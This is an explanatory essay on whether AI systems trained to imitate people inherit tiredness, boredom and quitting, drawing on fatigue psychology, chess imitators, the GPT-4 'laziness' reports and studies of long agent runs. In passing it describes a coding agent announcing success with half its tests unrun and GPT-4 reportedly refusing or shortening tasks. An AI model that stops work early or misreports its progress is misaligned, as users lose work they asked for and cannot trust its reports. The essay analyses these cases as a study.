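# Whether AI systems trained to imitate people inherit tiredness, boredom and giving up

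## What tiredness, boredom and giving up are in people, and what an imitator could copy

People stop working when they are tired, bored or discouraged, which limits what any one person can do. Many projects end this way, from novels to harmful ones such as frauds. An imitation learner is a system trained to produce what a person would say or do next in the same situation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as imitation learners of human writing, and some of them cut answers short, drop tasks or write that they need a break. Whether they have inherited this human limit matters for safety. The human-ceiling argument claims that an AI that imitates people is about as safe as the people it imitates, and it may tacitly assume that the AI tires as they do.

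### Tiredness, boredom and giving up

Tiredness here means mental fatigue, the state after long or demanding mental work in which further work feels harder and people become less willing to do it. Lack of sleep produces a similar state. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity under simulated workday conditions, distinguishes the "motivational" fatigue caused by mental effort from the "central" fatigue caused by sleep deprivation.

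Boredom can set in during the first minute of a dull task, without any exertion. A review, *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, defines it as an aversive state in which a person wants to engage in a meaningful activity but feels unable to. Some people are prone to it everywhere, while others feel it only in monotonous situations. According to *Getting trapped in a dead end?*, a study of self-control and goal adjustment, boredom signals that it might be better to let go of the current goal, as that goal loses value relative to others and the downsides of holding on to it grow. A more interesting task should therefore relieve boredom, whereas a tired person stays tired after switching tasks.

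Giving up is the act of ending the pursuit of a goal before reaching it, which psychologists call goal disengagement. Tiredness and boredom are feelings that make it more likely, but people who are rested and interested also give up when success looks out of reach, and exhausted people may carry on to meet a deadline. The difference matters for machines because anyone can observe a program ending a task early, but whether anything inside it corresponds to being tired or bored remains an open question.

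### Why people tire

The best-known account treats self-control as a limited resource. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for the state of having temporarily used it up. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group does a task that demands self-control, and another does a version that does not. Both groups then do a second task that demands self-control. If the first group does worse on this task, the experimenter infers depletion.

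For years, published results seemed to support the ego-depletion effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own meta-analysis found an effect of d = 0.62, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. Another team corrected for small-study bias and got an estimate close to zero. In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, reported results from 23 laboratories that ran the same standardized experiment, with 2,141 participants in total. The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

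Defenders of the resource account blame the replication's task. Baumeister's participants first formed a habit of crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then had to override that habit under complicated rules, on a page that was hard to read. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary with the same title as the study it criticizes, objects that the replication kept only the complicated rules. Englert and Bertrams likewise argue that a later multi-site test was inconclusive. The objection has some merit, because a task that tires nobody cannot test the effects of tiredness. But the resource account still lacks a reliable demonstration, and for the task the laboratories did use, the replication's confidence interval excludes any effect close to the old estimate.

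*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) explains effort without a depletable resource. The mental machinery behind planning and concentration can serve only a few tasks at once, so using it for one task means forgoing the next-best use. In this model, the feeling of effort comes from continually comparing the costs and benefits of the present task, and it motivates people to withdraw some of that machinery. Daydreaming is an example of a forgone use. It is pleasant and always available, and a hard task crowds it out more than an easy one does. *Feeling the force* extends this to long work at a fixed reward, where the balance of cost and reward worsens with time on task, so people should withdraw effort even though they have used nothing up.

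In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) criticize both the energy-shortage and opportunity-cost accounts of fatigue. They argue that a general shortage of energy would not explain why self-control suffers and vision does not, and that the brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental work. Against the opportunity-cost account, they argue that the brain could switch to a better activity without any feeling of fatigue, and that in burnout and depression fatigue keeps patients from enjoying the alternatives.

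Their own experiment lasted 6.25 hours. A letter appeared on a screen every 1.6 seconds, and 24 participants did hard versions of two tasks: sorting the letters under a rule that changed 12 times in 24 trials, and comparing each letter with the one three places back. Another 16 people did easy versions, with one rule change and a comparison one place back. Between blocks, everyone chose between a small reward with little or no drawback and 50 euros with a bigger drawback. The drawback was a delay, another half hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or the risk of losing a lottery.

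Over the day, only the hard group shifted toward options that involved less waiting or less of either kind of effort. The shift did not appear in the lottery choices. Neither time nor boredom explains the difference well, because both groups worked equally long at similar tasks. Accuracy on the letter tasks, where correct answers earned money, stayed above 80% in both groups. It fell slightly in both, with no evidence that it fell faster in the hard group.

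Brain scans suggested a possible mechanism. At the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate, a substance nerve cells use to signal to one another, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that supports cognitive control. The visual cortex showed no such difference. Glutamate may build up during hard mental work, and the brain may limit the build-up by making further control harder to exert. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from the choices. The difference in concentration came mainly from a fall in the easy group rather than the expected rise in the hard group. A second measure, how freely glutamate and the related substance glutamine diffuse, did rise after hard work. Wiehler and colleagues call their results correlational.

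Psychologists have not settled why people tire and stop. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists energy, opportunity cost and the limited number of processing units as rival explanations, adds the weakening of those units with use, and proposes that all of them contribute. The answer affects what an imitator could copy. If tiredness is a weighing of costs and benefits, a machine could in principle learn to do something like it. If it is a build-up of glutamate in brain tissue, the text people write can convey its effects and vocabulary but can't reproduce the build-up itself.

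### How an imitation learner is trained

The training data is a record of people at work. At each point it contains a history x, which is everything visible up to then, and the action a that the person took next. For a language model, the actions are words or pieces of words. The learner assigns a probability p(a | x) to every possible next action, and training adjusts its internal numbers to maximize the sum of log p(a | x) over all the actions people took. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum and heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

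"Stop" is one of those actions. Suppose the record contains 1,000 situations that look alike, and people quit in 30 of them. A learner that gives quitting the probability q scores 30 log q + 970 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.03. The objective therefore rewards the learner for quitting as often as people did in that situation, and has no term for finishing the job or being tired.

An imitator can detect a writer's tiredness only through what the record shows. Suppose people quit 1% of the time when fresh and 5% of the time when tired, and half the cases are of each kind. A learner that cannot tell the two apart will learn to quit 3% of the time in both. If the text contains signs of the writer's state, such as timestamps, sloppier spelling or an open complaint, the learner can raise the probability of quitting where a person would have been tired. An imitator could therefore copy the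 visible parts of fatigue, which are the words, the act of stopping, and the timing of stopping to the extent that something in the record predicts it.

### The stopping rate

The stopping rate is the chance of quitting at the next step, given that work has continued so far. A close counterpart in language models is the probability that the symbol marking the end of a text comes at step t, given that it has not come earlier. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) define this probability in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. The symbol also ends finished texts, so it counts as quitting only where work remains.

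Write r₁ for the stopping rate at the first step, r₂ for the rate at the second, and so on. The chance of still working after n steps is the chance of getting past every one of them:

S(n) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

With a constant rate of 1% per step, S(100) is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and half of all runs have ended by step 69. At 0.1%, the halfway point moves to step 693, so lowering the rate by less than one percentage point can let a long project get much further.

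A worker who doesn't tire would quit at a constant rate, because the chance of quitting at the next step does not depend on how much work came before. Fatigue should make the rate climb. Suppose one worker has a constant 1% chance of quitting at each step, while another's chance starts at 0.02% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with every step. After 100 steps, each has about a 36% chance of still being at work, so a single measurement at that point would not tell them apart. After 200 steps, the chance is 13% for the constant worker and less than 2% for the tiring one.

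Du and colleagues also prove that every language model built on the Transformer, the standard design, ends its text with probability 1 if left to run. This guarantee is weak, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping at each step satisfies it, and that is too low to call giving up. Other designs lack even this guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of stopping is always above zero but shrinks so fast that the text has about a 30% chance of never ending.

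Researchers have used the same arithmetic for failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a person would need. A constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time fitted the data fairly well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Failing differs from quitting, since a system can work to the end and get the answer wrong, but researchers can study both with the same methods and face the same pitfalls.

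The main mistake to avoid is pooling tasks with different stopping rates, which can make a worker seem to grow more persistent when no rate has changed. Suppose half of all tasks have a stopping rate of 10% per step and the other half a rate of 1%. The average rate starts at 5.5%, but by step 50 nearly all runs of the first kind have ended, so the average among the remaining runs is close to 1%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this effect undermines later claims, including one by Ord, that AI systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The pooled curves are also compatible with a risk that rises within every task.

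Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the risk is constant within a task, completing it twice is as hard as completing one task twice as long. If the risk rises during the task, two short runs are easier than one long one. In METR's data, this comparison doesn't clearly support a falling risk for any model. In an older release of the data, it is evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer release, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

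Measuring when a model stops requires distinguishing runs it ended itself from runs cut off by the experimenter's limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the step at which a language model ends an episode, with a limit of 20 steps, and treats runs that reach the limit as incomplete observations rather than stops.

### From text predictor to agent

Commercial language models are trained by more than imitation. In pretraining, the first stage, the model imitates people as described above, by learning to predict mostly human-written text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent. It often includes more imitation, on examples of good answers, and it also includes reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a high score. The score can favor finishing or brevity, and it can make the model stop more or less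 often than people do.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The result of each step joins the text the model uses to choose its next action.

That text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can use at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the surrounding software may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. A new context contains nothing from earlier work unless someone adds it.

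The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, sends it messages and determines when a run ends. It may cut a run off after a fixed number of steps, or reply "continue" whenever the model stops. Many products also have an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. An observer who sees only that the work ended cannot tell whether the model or the harness ended it.

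### What "the AI got tired" can mean

Expressed weariness is any statement in a model's output about being tired, bored or wanting to stop. Early stopping is ending a task before it is done when the model could have continued. Its opposite is persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete. An effort limit is a condition that builds up with work, reduces further work and lifts with rest.

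Any of these can occur without the others. A chatbot may joke that it needs a coffee and then complete the job. A coding agent may announce success with half the tests still to run and never mention fatigue. If it is as likely to do this at step 5 as at step 500, it stops early without an effort limit. A worker can have an effort limit and never quit, but their work becomes less thorough as the hours pass.

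Wiehler and colleagues asked participants to rate their fatigue through the day. The ratings rose about equally in both groups, but only the group with the hard tasks changed its choices. Participants may have rated their fatigue relative to their own day, without knowing what the other group was doing. Either way, their reports of tiredness were a poor guide to the change in their willingness to work, even though they had bodies whose state they could sense.

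### Four tests of an effort limit

If an effort limit comes from something that builds up with work, we can look for one by checking whether output falls with time on task when all else is equal. That condition is difficult to meet, because the late items must be as hard as the early ones and the worker must have the same tools and information throughout.

Rest should reverse the tiredness that work causes. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* finds that people adjust the length of an effort as they go, rather than fully planning it in advance, to keep an accumulating strain within bounds. Over repeated rounds of work, this is possible only if the strain falls during the pauses. An experimenter can separate the effects of a pause and a cleared history more cleanly in a language model than in people, by leaving the model idle with its whole history in view or by clearing the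 history without a pause.

Switching people to a different task helps show whether a change in their performance comes from their own condition or from the first task. Boredom with one job, or the effect of a problem that gets harder toward the end, should disappear when the work changes. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work and another group relaxing videos, and tested both before and after on choices about gains and losses. They report that choices became less stable after the mental work, which shows that something carried over but not that people tried less hard.

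Finally, if performance declines because of a real limit, higher stakes should only partly offset the decline. If a large enough reward removes it entirely, the worker had spare capacity but was unwilling to use it for a smaller reward.

| Test | Answer for people | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Does output fall with time on task, all else equal? | Yes, though pay can mask it | Wiehler and colleagues: paid accuracy slipped only slightly, while willingness to take on more effort fell after hard work |
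| Does rest or a reset restore it? | Yes, by common experience; the mechanism is open | *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* fits this; Wiehler and colleagues did not test recovery |
| Does it carry over to a different task? | Yes after hours of hard work; doubtful after a short laboratory task | Wiehler and colleagues for the long case, Hagger and colleagues for the short one |
| Does raising the stakes offset it only in part? | Stakes do offset it; that they do so only in part is less certain | Wiehler and colleagues cite better performance for higher pay even in exhausted people |

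The answer on stakes has the weakest support. Wiehler and colleagues paid for correct answers but did not vary the amount, so their experiment cannot show how much a larger reward would have helped anyone keep going. Burnout suggests that incentives stop working beyond some point, but it is a months-long illness rather than tiredness after a long afternoon. The experiment is cheaper to run with a language model, but the model receives only text about what is at stake, not pay, so a change in its stopping rate would show how it responds to a description of the stakes.

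## The view that imitators take over human quitting

An imitation learner could give up as often as people do without having anything inside it that tires. Training rewards it for matching people's quitting rate at each point in a job. If it then picks its actions at random according to the learned probabilities, its chance of still being at work after any number of steps matches theirs. If the history shows how long the work has lasted, the copied quitting rate can rise with the hours, as a tired person's does, which would look much like fatigue to an outside observer.

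The argument does not depend on why people stop. The imitator copies the quitting whether the cause is glutamate, the appeal of other activities or discouragement. The fact that a computer has no prefrontal cortex therefore does not refute the view.

For an imitator to quit as often as people do, its training data must, above all, include people quitting. Its rate of quitting also depends on how it chooses its actions. Where people quit 3% of the time, a system that always takes the most probable action would never quit as long as some way of carrying on has a probability above 3%, even if it has learned the human rate exactly. The system must also stay in situations like those in its training data. If it works much faster than people, or makes mistakes they would not, it can end up with a history no person has faced, and the data then does not determine how often it will quit.

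### Resignation in chess

Online chess meets that last condition unusually well, because a player who sees no hope can resign and the website records it. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) used such records to train Allie, a program meant to play like a person rather than as strongly as possible. The training set held 91 million blitz games from the website Lichess, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie is a Transformer that started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and predicts moves the way a language model predicts words. Its vocabulary of about 2,000 moves includes resignation. Separate outputs estimate how many seconds a person would think and who will win.

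Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning when it gave resignation a higher probability than any legal move and its estimate of the outcome was below −0.9, where −1 is a certain loss. By this rule, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the test positions in which the human player had resigned, and in 0.1% of those in which the player had not. Its predicted thinking times correlated with people's at r = 0.697, accounting for about half the variation in how long people thought. The predictions tended to be too short, probably because most blitz moves take less than five seconds, which makes a low prediction safer.

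A later chess imitator was worse than Allie at predicting when people resign. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested their model on about 1.5 million positions, of which only 0.5% ended in a human resignation. The model flagged 44.9% of these resignations, and 29.2% of its flags were correct. When people resign so rarely, even a low rate of false alarms can noticeably reduce the share of flags that are correct. If the share of resignations was also 0.5% in Allie's test, then out of 100,000 positions Allie would have matched 432 of the 500 human resignations and resigned in about 100 positions where the person played on. Roughly four in five of its resignations would then have matched a human one.

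The tests are not directly comparable. Dziwniel and Lu included faster and slower games, and in training they weighted the rare resignations 20 times as heavily as other positions, which encourages false alarms. Allie's figures come from a rule that lets it resign only when it predicts a loss. Even so, we can't assume that 86.4% is typical of chess imitators.

Resigning a lost game also differs from giving up out of tiredness, because the player resigns when success is out of reach. Allie's input consists of the moves of the current game, both players' ratings and the time limits, so only the quality of the moves could indicate that a player has been playing for six hours. Allie should therefore resign under the same conditions in its hundredth game of the night as in its first.

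Dziwniel and Lu studied time pressure, which is closer to fatigue because it makes people play worse. Their model receives both players' remaining time and the recent pace of play as input. In positions where the human players had less than 5% of their time left, the humans blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%. An otherwise identical model trained without the clock blundered 9.5% of the time. When the researchers gave the first model the same positions with a clock that falsely showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

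The model does the same amount of computing for each move whatever the clock shows. It played worse when the clock showed little time because people play worse in a hurry, and changing the clock reading was enough to undo the effect. If imitators copy quitting in the same way, their stopping rate should depend on cues in the history, and anyone who can change those cues can change the rate, whereas a limit on effort would be harder to remove.

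Designers can also make the amount of computing an imitator does follow the human pattern of effort. Zhang and colleagues built a version of Allie that searched ahead through possible moves for longer when it predicted that a person would think for longer. Its computing followed the human pattern only because the designers had connected the two. In games against people, this version's playing strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average, compared with 80 for a version that spread the same amount of search evenly.

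### GPT-4 and the "winter break"

For language models, the best-known case is much less clear. In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, the model behind it, had become lazy. According to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, many users reported shorter and less detailed code after OpenAI's developer event on November 6. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* adds that others noticed it refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving. OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since November 11. Semafor quotes the company as adding that the behavior "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix.

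Some users suspected that the current date, rather than a change to the model, was making ChatGPT do less. The date was included in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. People slow down in December, so the model might have learned from their writing to do less in that month. This guess became known as the "winter break hypothesis".

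Rob Lynch, a developer, tested it on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. He gave it the same programming task repeatedly, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which means that so large a gap would almost never occur if the two prompts had the same effect.

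CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result, and SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* names the researcher Ian Arawjo as a critic of the hypothesis. The Ximalaya Technology Team describes a repeat with 80 answers per month that found p ≈ 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is only weak evidence against Lynch's result. Lynch's p-value implies that the two means differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and a test with 80 answers per month would fail to detect a real effect of that size more than 40% of the time.

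More seriously, he compared only two prompts. Collecting more answers would make it more certain that these two prompts produce different outputs, but not that the month is the reason, since almost any small change to a prompt can shift a model's output. To separate the effect of the month from that of the wording, he would need to test many dates in each month.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) later tested a much wider range of dates in nine other models. In *Dating the Model*, they put each date of 2024 in the system prompt. On a set of math problems, one model's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between its best and worst dates. They looked for a pattern in the results on multiple-choice questions and found none. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as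 expected by chance. A strong December slump common to all models would have made them agree more often. In one model, rewording the system prompt made accuracy vary as much as changing the date did.

Those results concern correct answers, and a model could write less in December without making more mistakes. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured length in *The Date You Didn't Set*. Across six openly available models, switching between two dates within 2024–2026 changed an answer's length by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. These figures describe changes in individual answers, not whether answers are longer overall in one month, but they make a 5% gap between two dates less surprising. The dates with the largest effect differed between models. The month mattered most for two models from Meta, one of which responded most distinctly to January dates, while the year mattered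 most for two others. Zahran and colleagues leave open whether dates have any special influence or the models are sensitive to every part of the system prompt.

Even if Lynch was right about December, his test would show that the model responded to a date, not that it got tired. The shorter answers didn't come from accumulated work, and the model could write longer ones without rest as soon as the prompt said May. Lynch measured only the length of the answers, not whether the code was complete, so the shorter ones weren't necessarily unfinished. The hypothesis also requires that people write less, or less thoroughly, in December and that the model learned this from its training text, but he tested neither claim.

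The complaints began in November, soon after OpenAI had announced a new model and before the system prompt could show a December date, so a learned winter break explains their timing poorly. James Zou, who had studied earlier versions of GPT-4, told CIO Dive that the episode resembled the unintended changes in behavior that he and his colleagues had reported that July. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy, but he did not give a cause. A successful fix would not show whether GPT-4 had copied the habit from people, because developers can train away a copied habit as well as a fault they introduced themselves. The cause remains unknown, but as with later complaints about coding agents, post-training and product settings are at least as plausible as a learned winter break.

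### What published text leaves out

The main objection to this view is that published text is mostly finished work. An author who abandons a novel on page 90 usually publishes nothing, and a finished 300-page novel doesn't show the breaks its author took. A model trained on published novels therefore learns mostly from the work of authors who carried on.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let r be the true share of people who quit at some step, a the share of abandoned work that reaches the training data, and b the share of continued work that does. The stopping rate in the data is then

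r′ = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

If abandoned and continued work are equally likely to reach the data (a = b), the quitting rate in the data, r′, equals the true rate, r. Suppose instead that 5% of people quit, and that 1% of abandoned work and 50% of continued work reach the data. The rate in the data is about 0.1%, nearly fifty times lower than the true rate. A learner could match that rate exactly and still quit far less often than the people it imitates.

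The text also doesn't show the writer's breaks. A writer may sleep between two sentences, or put the manuscript away for a year, but on the page one sentence follows the other. Revision removes many of the passages the writer wrote while tired. The model therefore learns to continue from one sentence to the next as if a rested person had written the whole book in one sitting. Imitating such text would give the model more persistence than any writer has.

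Post-training can widen the gap, because its examples typically show an assistant seeing a request through. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters. Language models playing customers behaved much like the real people who went on to buy, but stayed too engaged when playing those who did not. The proposed explanation is that the data used to train assistants contains almost no real disengagement, such as a curt "busy", a promise to think about it, or silence. The study infers this from the pattern of errors, which is reasonable because a general tendency to be wordy or agreeable should have distorted the simulated buyers too.

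In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency to keep going in ordinary chats. They gave nine assistant models a real user's opening message and the chatbot's reply, and asked them to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would leave. Depending on the model, the simulated user continued the conversation 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, and left about equally often whether or not the real user had left. All nine models scored worse than a coin flip at predicting endings. Human volunteers given the same task scored better than a coin flip, so the opening exchange did contain usable clues.

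### Records of people stopping

Defenders of the view can reply that people leave plenty of text unfinished. Online forums contain questions whose posters never came back and serial stories that break off after a few chapters. Code-sharing sites hold projects their owners abandoned, sometimes with a note explaining why. People on forums also talk about stopping, such as when they advise each other to go to bed, but a model can repeat that advice without stopping.

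Chat logs are more useful, because they show where each user left. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate the user, rather than the assistant, in about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. After the assistant's last message in each conversation, the models had to produce a marker meaning that the user was done. On conversations from a different collection, the larger model had an F1 score of 63.5 out of 100 for predicting these endings. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the true endings and raises few false alarms. Assistant models told to play the user, and to end the chat once they had what they wanted, did much worse. GPT-4o scored 1.4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 15.3.

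This is good evidence for the view's central claim. A small model that had seen people leave learned a good deal about when they leave, while a capable assistant hardly ever got this right, even with an instruction to stop. But many users leave a chat because they have their answer, not because they have given up, and Naous and colleagues note that people typically go without giving the assistant any explicit feedback. An imitator trained on these logs therefore learns when users leave without learning to tell satisfied users from discouraged ones.

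An imitator can also learn to stop too soon. *PlatoLM* (2023) describes another model of chatbot users, trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. Its designers decided against a marker for the end of a conversation because it would often have ended dialogues after one or two rounds, a problem they attributed to the uneven lengths of the ShareGPT conversations. They also noted that when a user stops asking questions, it is hard to tell whether the topic is finished or the user is only pausing. In place of the marker, they cleared the history and started a new session whenever the text passed a fixed length, so the designers decided whether and when this imitator quit.

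Online shopping records come closer to showing abandonment itself. *OPeRA* (2025) covers 527 shopping sessions and lists "terminate" as an action alongside clicking and typing. Sessions average 11.11 actions, of which 0.39, or about 3.5%, are terminations. The dataset also includes shoppers' reasons for their actions, which ordinary logs lack. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) scores models on similar data by whether they can predict if a session ends in a purchase or a termination. In chess, *UniMaia* (2026) includes a version trained to predict whether a game ends by checkmate, resignation, draw or running out of time, so giving up is labelled separately from losing on time.

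### Which training data would pass quitting on

An imitator can learn to quit only if its data shows people stopping while work remains, along with earlier events that help predict the stop. Chess records meet this requirement well. Shopping records meet it if they distinguish leaving from buying. The user's side of chat logs meets it in part, since satisfied and discouraged users leave in the same way. A model can learn from unfinished stories and abandoned software projects that work sometimes stops partway, but the reasons are often missing from the text. A model trained only on finished books, articles and model answers would learn very little quitting and should be more persistent than their authors.

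Passing on tiredness would require more detailed records, which follow the same people through long stretches of work and include the time of day and the pauses. An imitator trained on recordings of whole working days might well slow down in the afternoon and stop in the evening. If it copied this the way Dziwniel and Lu's model copied time trouble, setting its clock back to nine in the morning would restore much of its pace. Ordinary published text has few timestamps, so a language model can learn from it how people write about being tired, but little about how long they worked before they quit.

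## The view that nothing in the system tires

A person's behavior depends on the situation and on the state of their body. Two clerks can look at the same page and act differently because one of them worked through the night. A language model has no counterpart to that bodily state. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so the probability it assigns to each possible next word depends only on those weights and on the text in its context window. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same text produces the same probabilities on the first request of the day and on the millionth.

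According to the argument from fixed weights, effort can be limited only if something builds up during work, as glutamate may do in the prefrontal cortex. A model's weights don't change as it works, so earlier work can affect later work only through the text. The computer also stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. If the argument is right, a pause should have no effect on a model unless a clock reading enters the text, and a fresh context should immediately remove every effect of earlier work. People, by contrast, recover after a night's sleep even though they remember the day before.

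The argument does not cover some systems. If a model's weights changed as it worked, they could in principle change for the worse. A harness can also save notes and add them to later contexts, so a discouraging note from a failed session may appear in the next one.

A harder objection is that the text itself could act like fatigue, building up with work and reducing further work. The text grows with every step, and a longer history could make a model do less. Work also uses up the context window, and some developers train models to track how much of it is left. Fixed weights rule out a hidden reserve that work drains, but only experiments can show whether a model's work declines over a long session.

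### Errors that lead to more errors

Models get worse over long runs, even at very simple work. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any decline must come from carrying out the steps.

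Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant risk of error on each turn can't fully explain the failures.

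Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history or its content caused the decline. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did somewhat worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect.

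This experiment is strong evidence against tiredness, because the researchers had written the answers in those histories and the model had done none of the work. A history full of mistakes still made a model perform badly, while a correct history of the same length let the largest models perform as well as they did at the start. Correcting a tired person's earlier mistakes would not restore their performance.

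Pretraining is a plausible cause of the decline, because it also teaches a model that a page full of wrong sums usually continues with another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues suggest this origin for the effect, which they call self-conditioning. If they are right, the model inherits the decline from imitation, but it copies the accuracy of the preceding text, which need not have anything to do with the writer's fatigue.

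The remedies fit this explanation. Showing one model only the most recent turns improved its accuracy, with no pause in the work. This worked because the task requires only the latest total, and it would fail on tasks where the model needs something from further back. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Or earlier turns may influence them less because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history.

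The decline also depended on the kind of work. When the task was only to look up numbers, or only to add two given numbers, accuracy stayed near perfect over long runs. The decline came from having to keep a running total while doing both. We would expect a bookkeeper at the end of a long shift to make mistakes on the look-ups too.

Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes. They warn that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Errors in planning and memory, such as forgetting an instruction, made up a larger share of the failures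 in tasks that required more steps.

The task length at which agents broke down differed widely between these settings. An agent controlling a simulated robot could fail on a three-step task, while web agents handled tasks of that length. Three steps are too few to tire anyone, so the kind of task must matter more there than the amount of work. But Wang and colleagues' seven types of failure do not include stopping early, so their counts can't show how often an agent quit.

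### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, call the decline "cognitive fatigue", a term borrowed from people, and measure it by combining three signals from inside the model as it writes. The first is how much attention, the weighting by which a Transformer draws on earlier text, still goes to the opening of the prompt. The second is drift, the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. The third is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Very low entropy goes with repetitive text and very high entropy with indecision.

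They convert each signal to a penalty between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × (loss of attention) + 0.35 × (entropy outside a healthy band) + 0.25 × (drift)

Marwah and colleagues studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion weights, small by current standards, and ran most of their tests on another small model, OPT-2.7B. No output was longer than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a paragraph. Across 27,405 outputs, the index rose with length and correlated with repetition (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.86). On one set of questions, it separated the most repetitive quarter of outputs from the rest with a score of about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

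Entropy alone scored about 0.95 on the same test, so most of the success may reflect how predictable repetitive text is. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Attention alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, although it has the largest weight in the index. Marwah and colleagues justify the weight by saying that attention is important for following instructions, but the test did not measure how well models follow instructions.

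This may be fatigue only in the sense that performance gets worse with length. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because a model's attention weights add up to 1 and the share left for a fixed prompt tends to shrink as text is added. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 64-token prompt would get half of it after 64 further tokens and a third after 128, whether or not the writing had got worse.

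The timing doesn't fit tiredness either, because the index rose most steeply within the first five tokens. Two experiments also lengthened a model's input without making it do more work beforehand. In one, Marwah and colleagues supplied a context of 1,446 tokens, and attention to the prompt was near zero from the start, before the model had written anything. In the other, which Ma and Liu (2025) describe in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, padding the input with irrelevant material lowered accuracy even when the model could still repeat all the evidence it needed.

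The threshold for fatigue is also questionable. Marwah and colleagues set the healthy range for entropy at 3.8 to 5.0, but all nine models averaged below 3.8, so by that standard every model is typically unhealthy. The fatigue alarm is triggered when the index reaches 0.5, and the index averaged above 0.8 on all three sets of questions.

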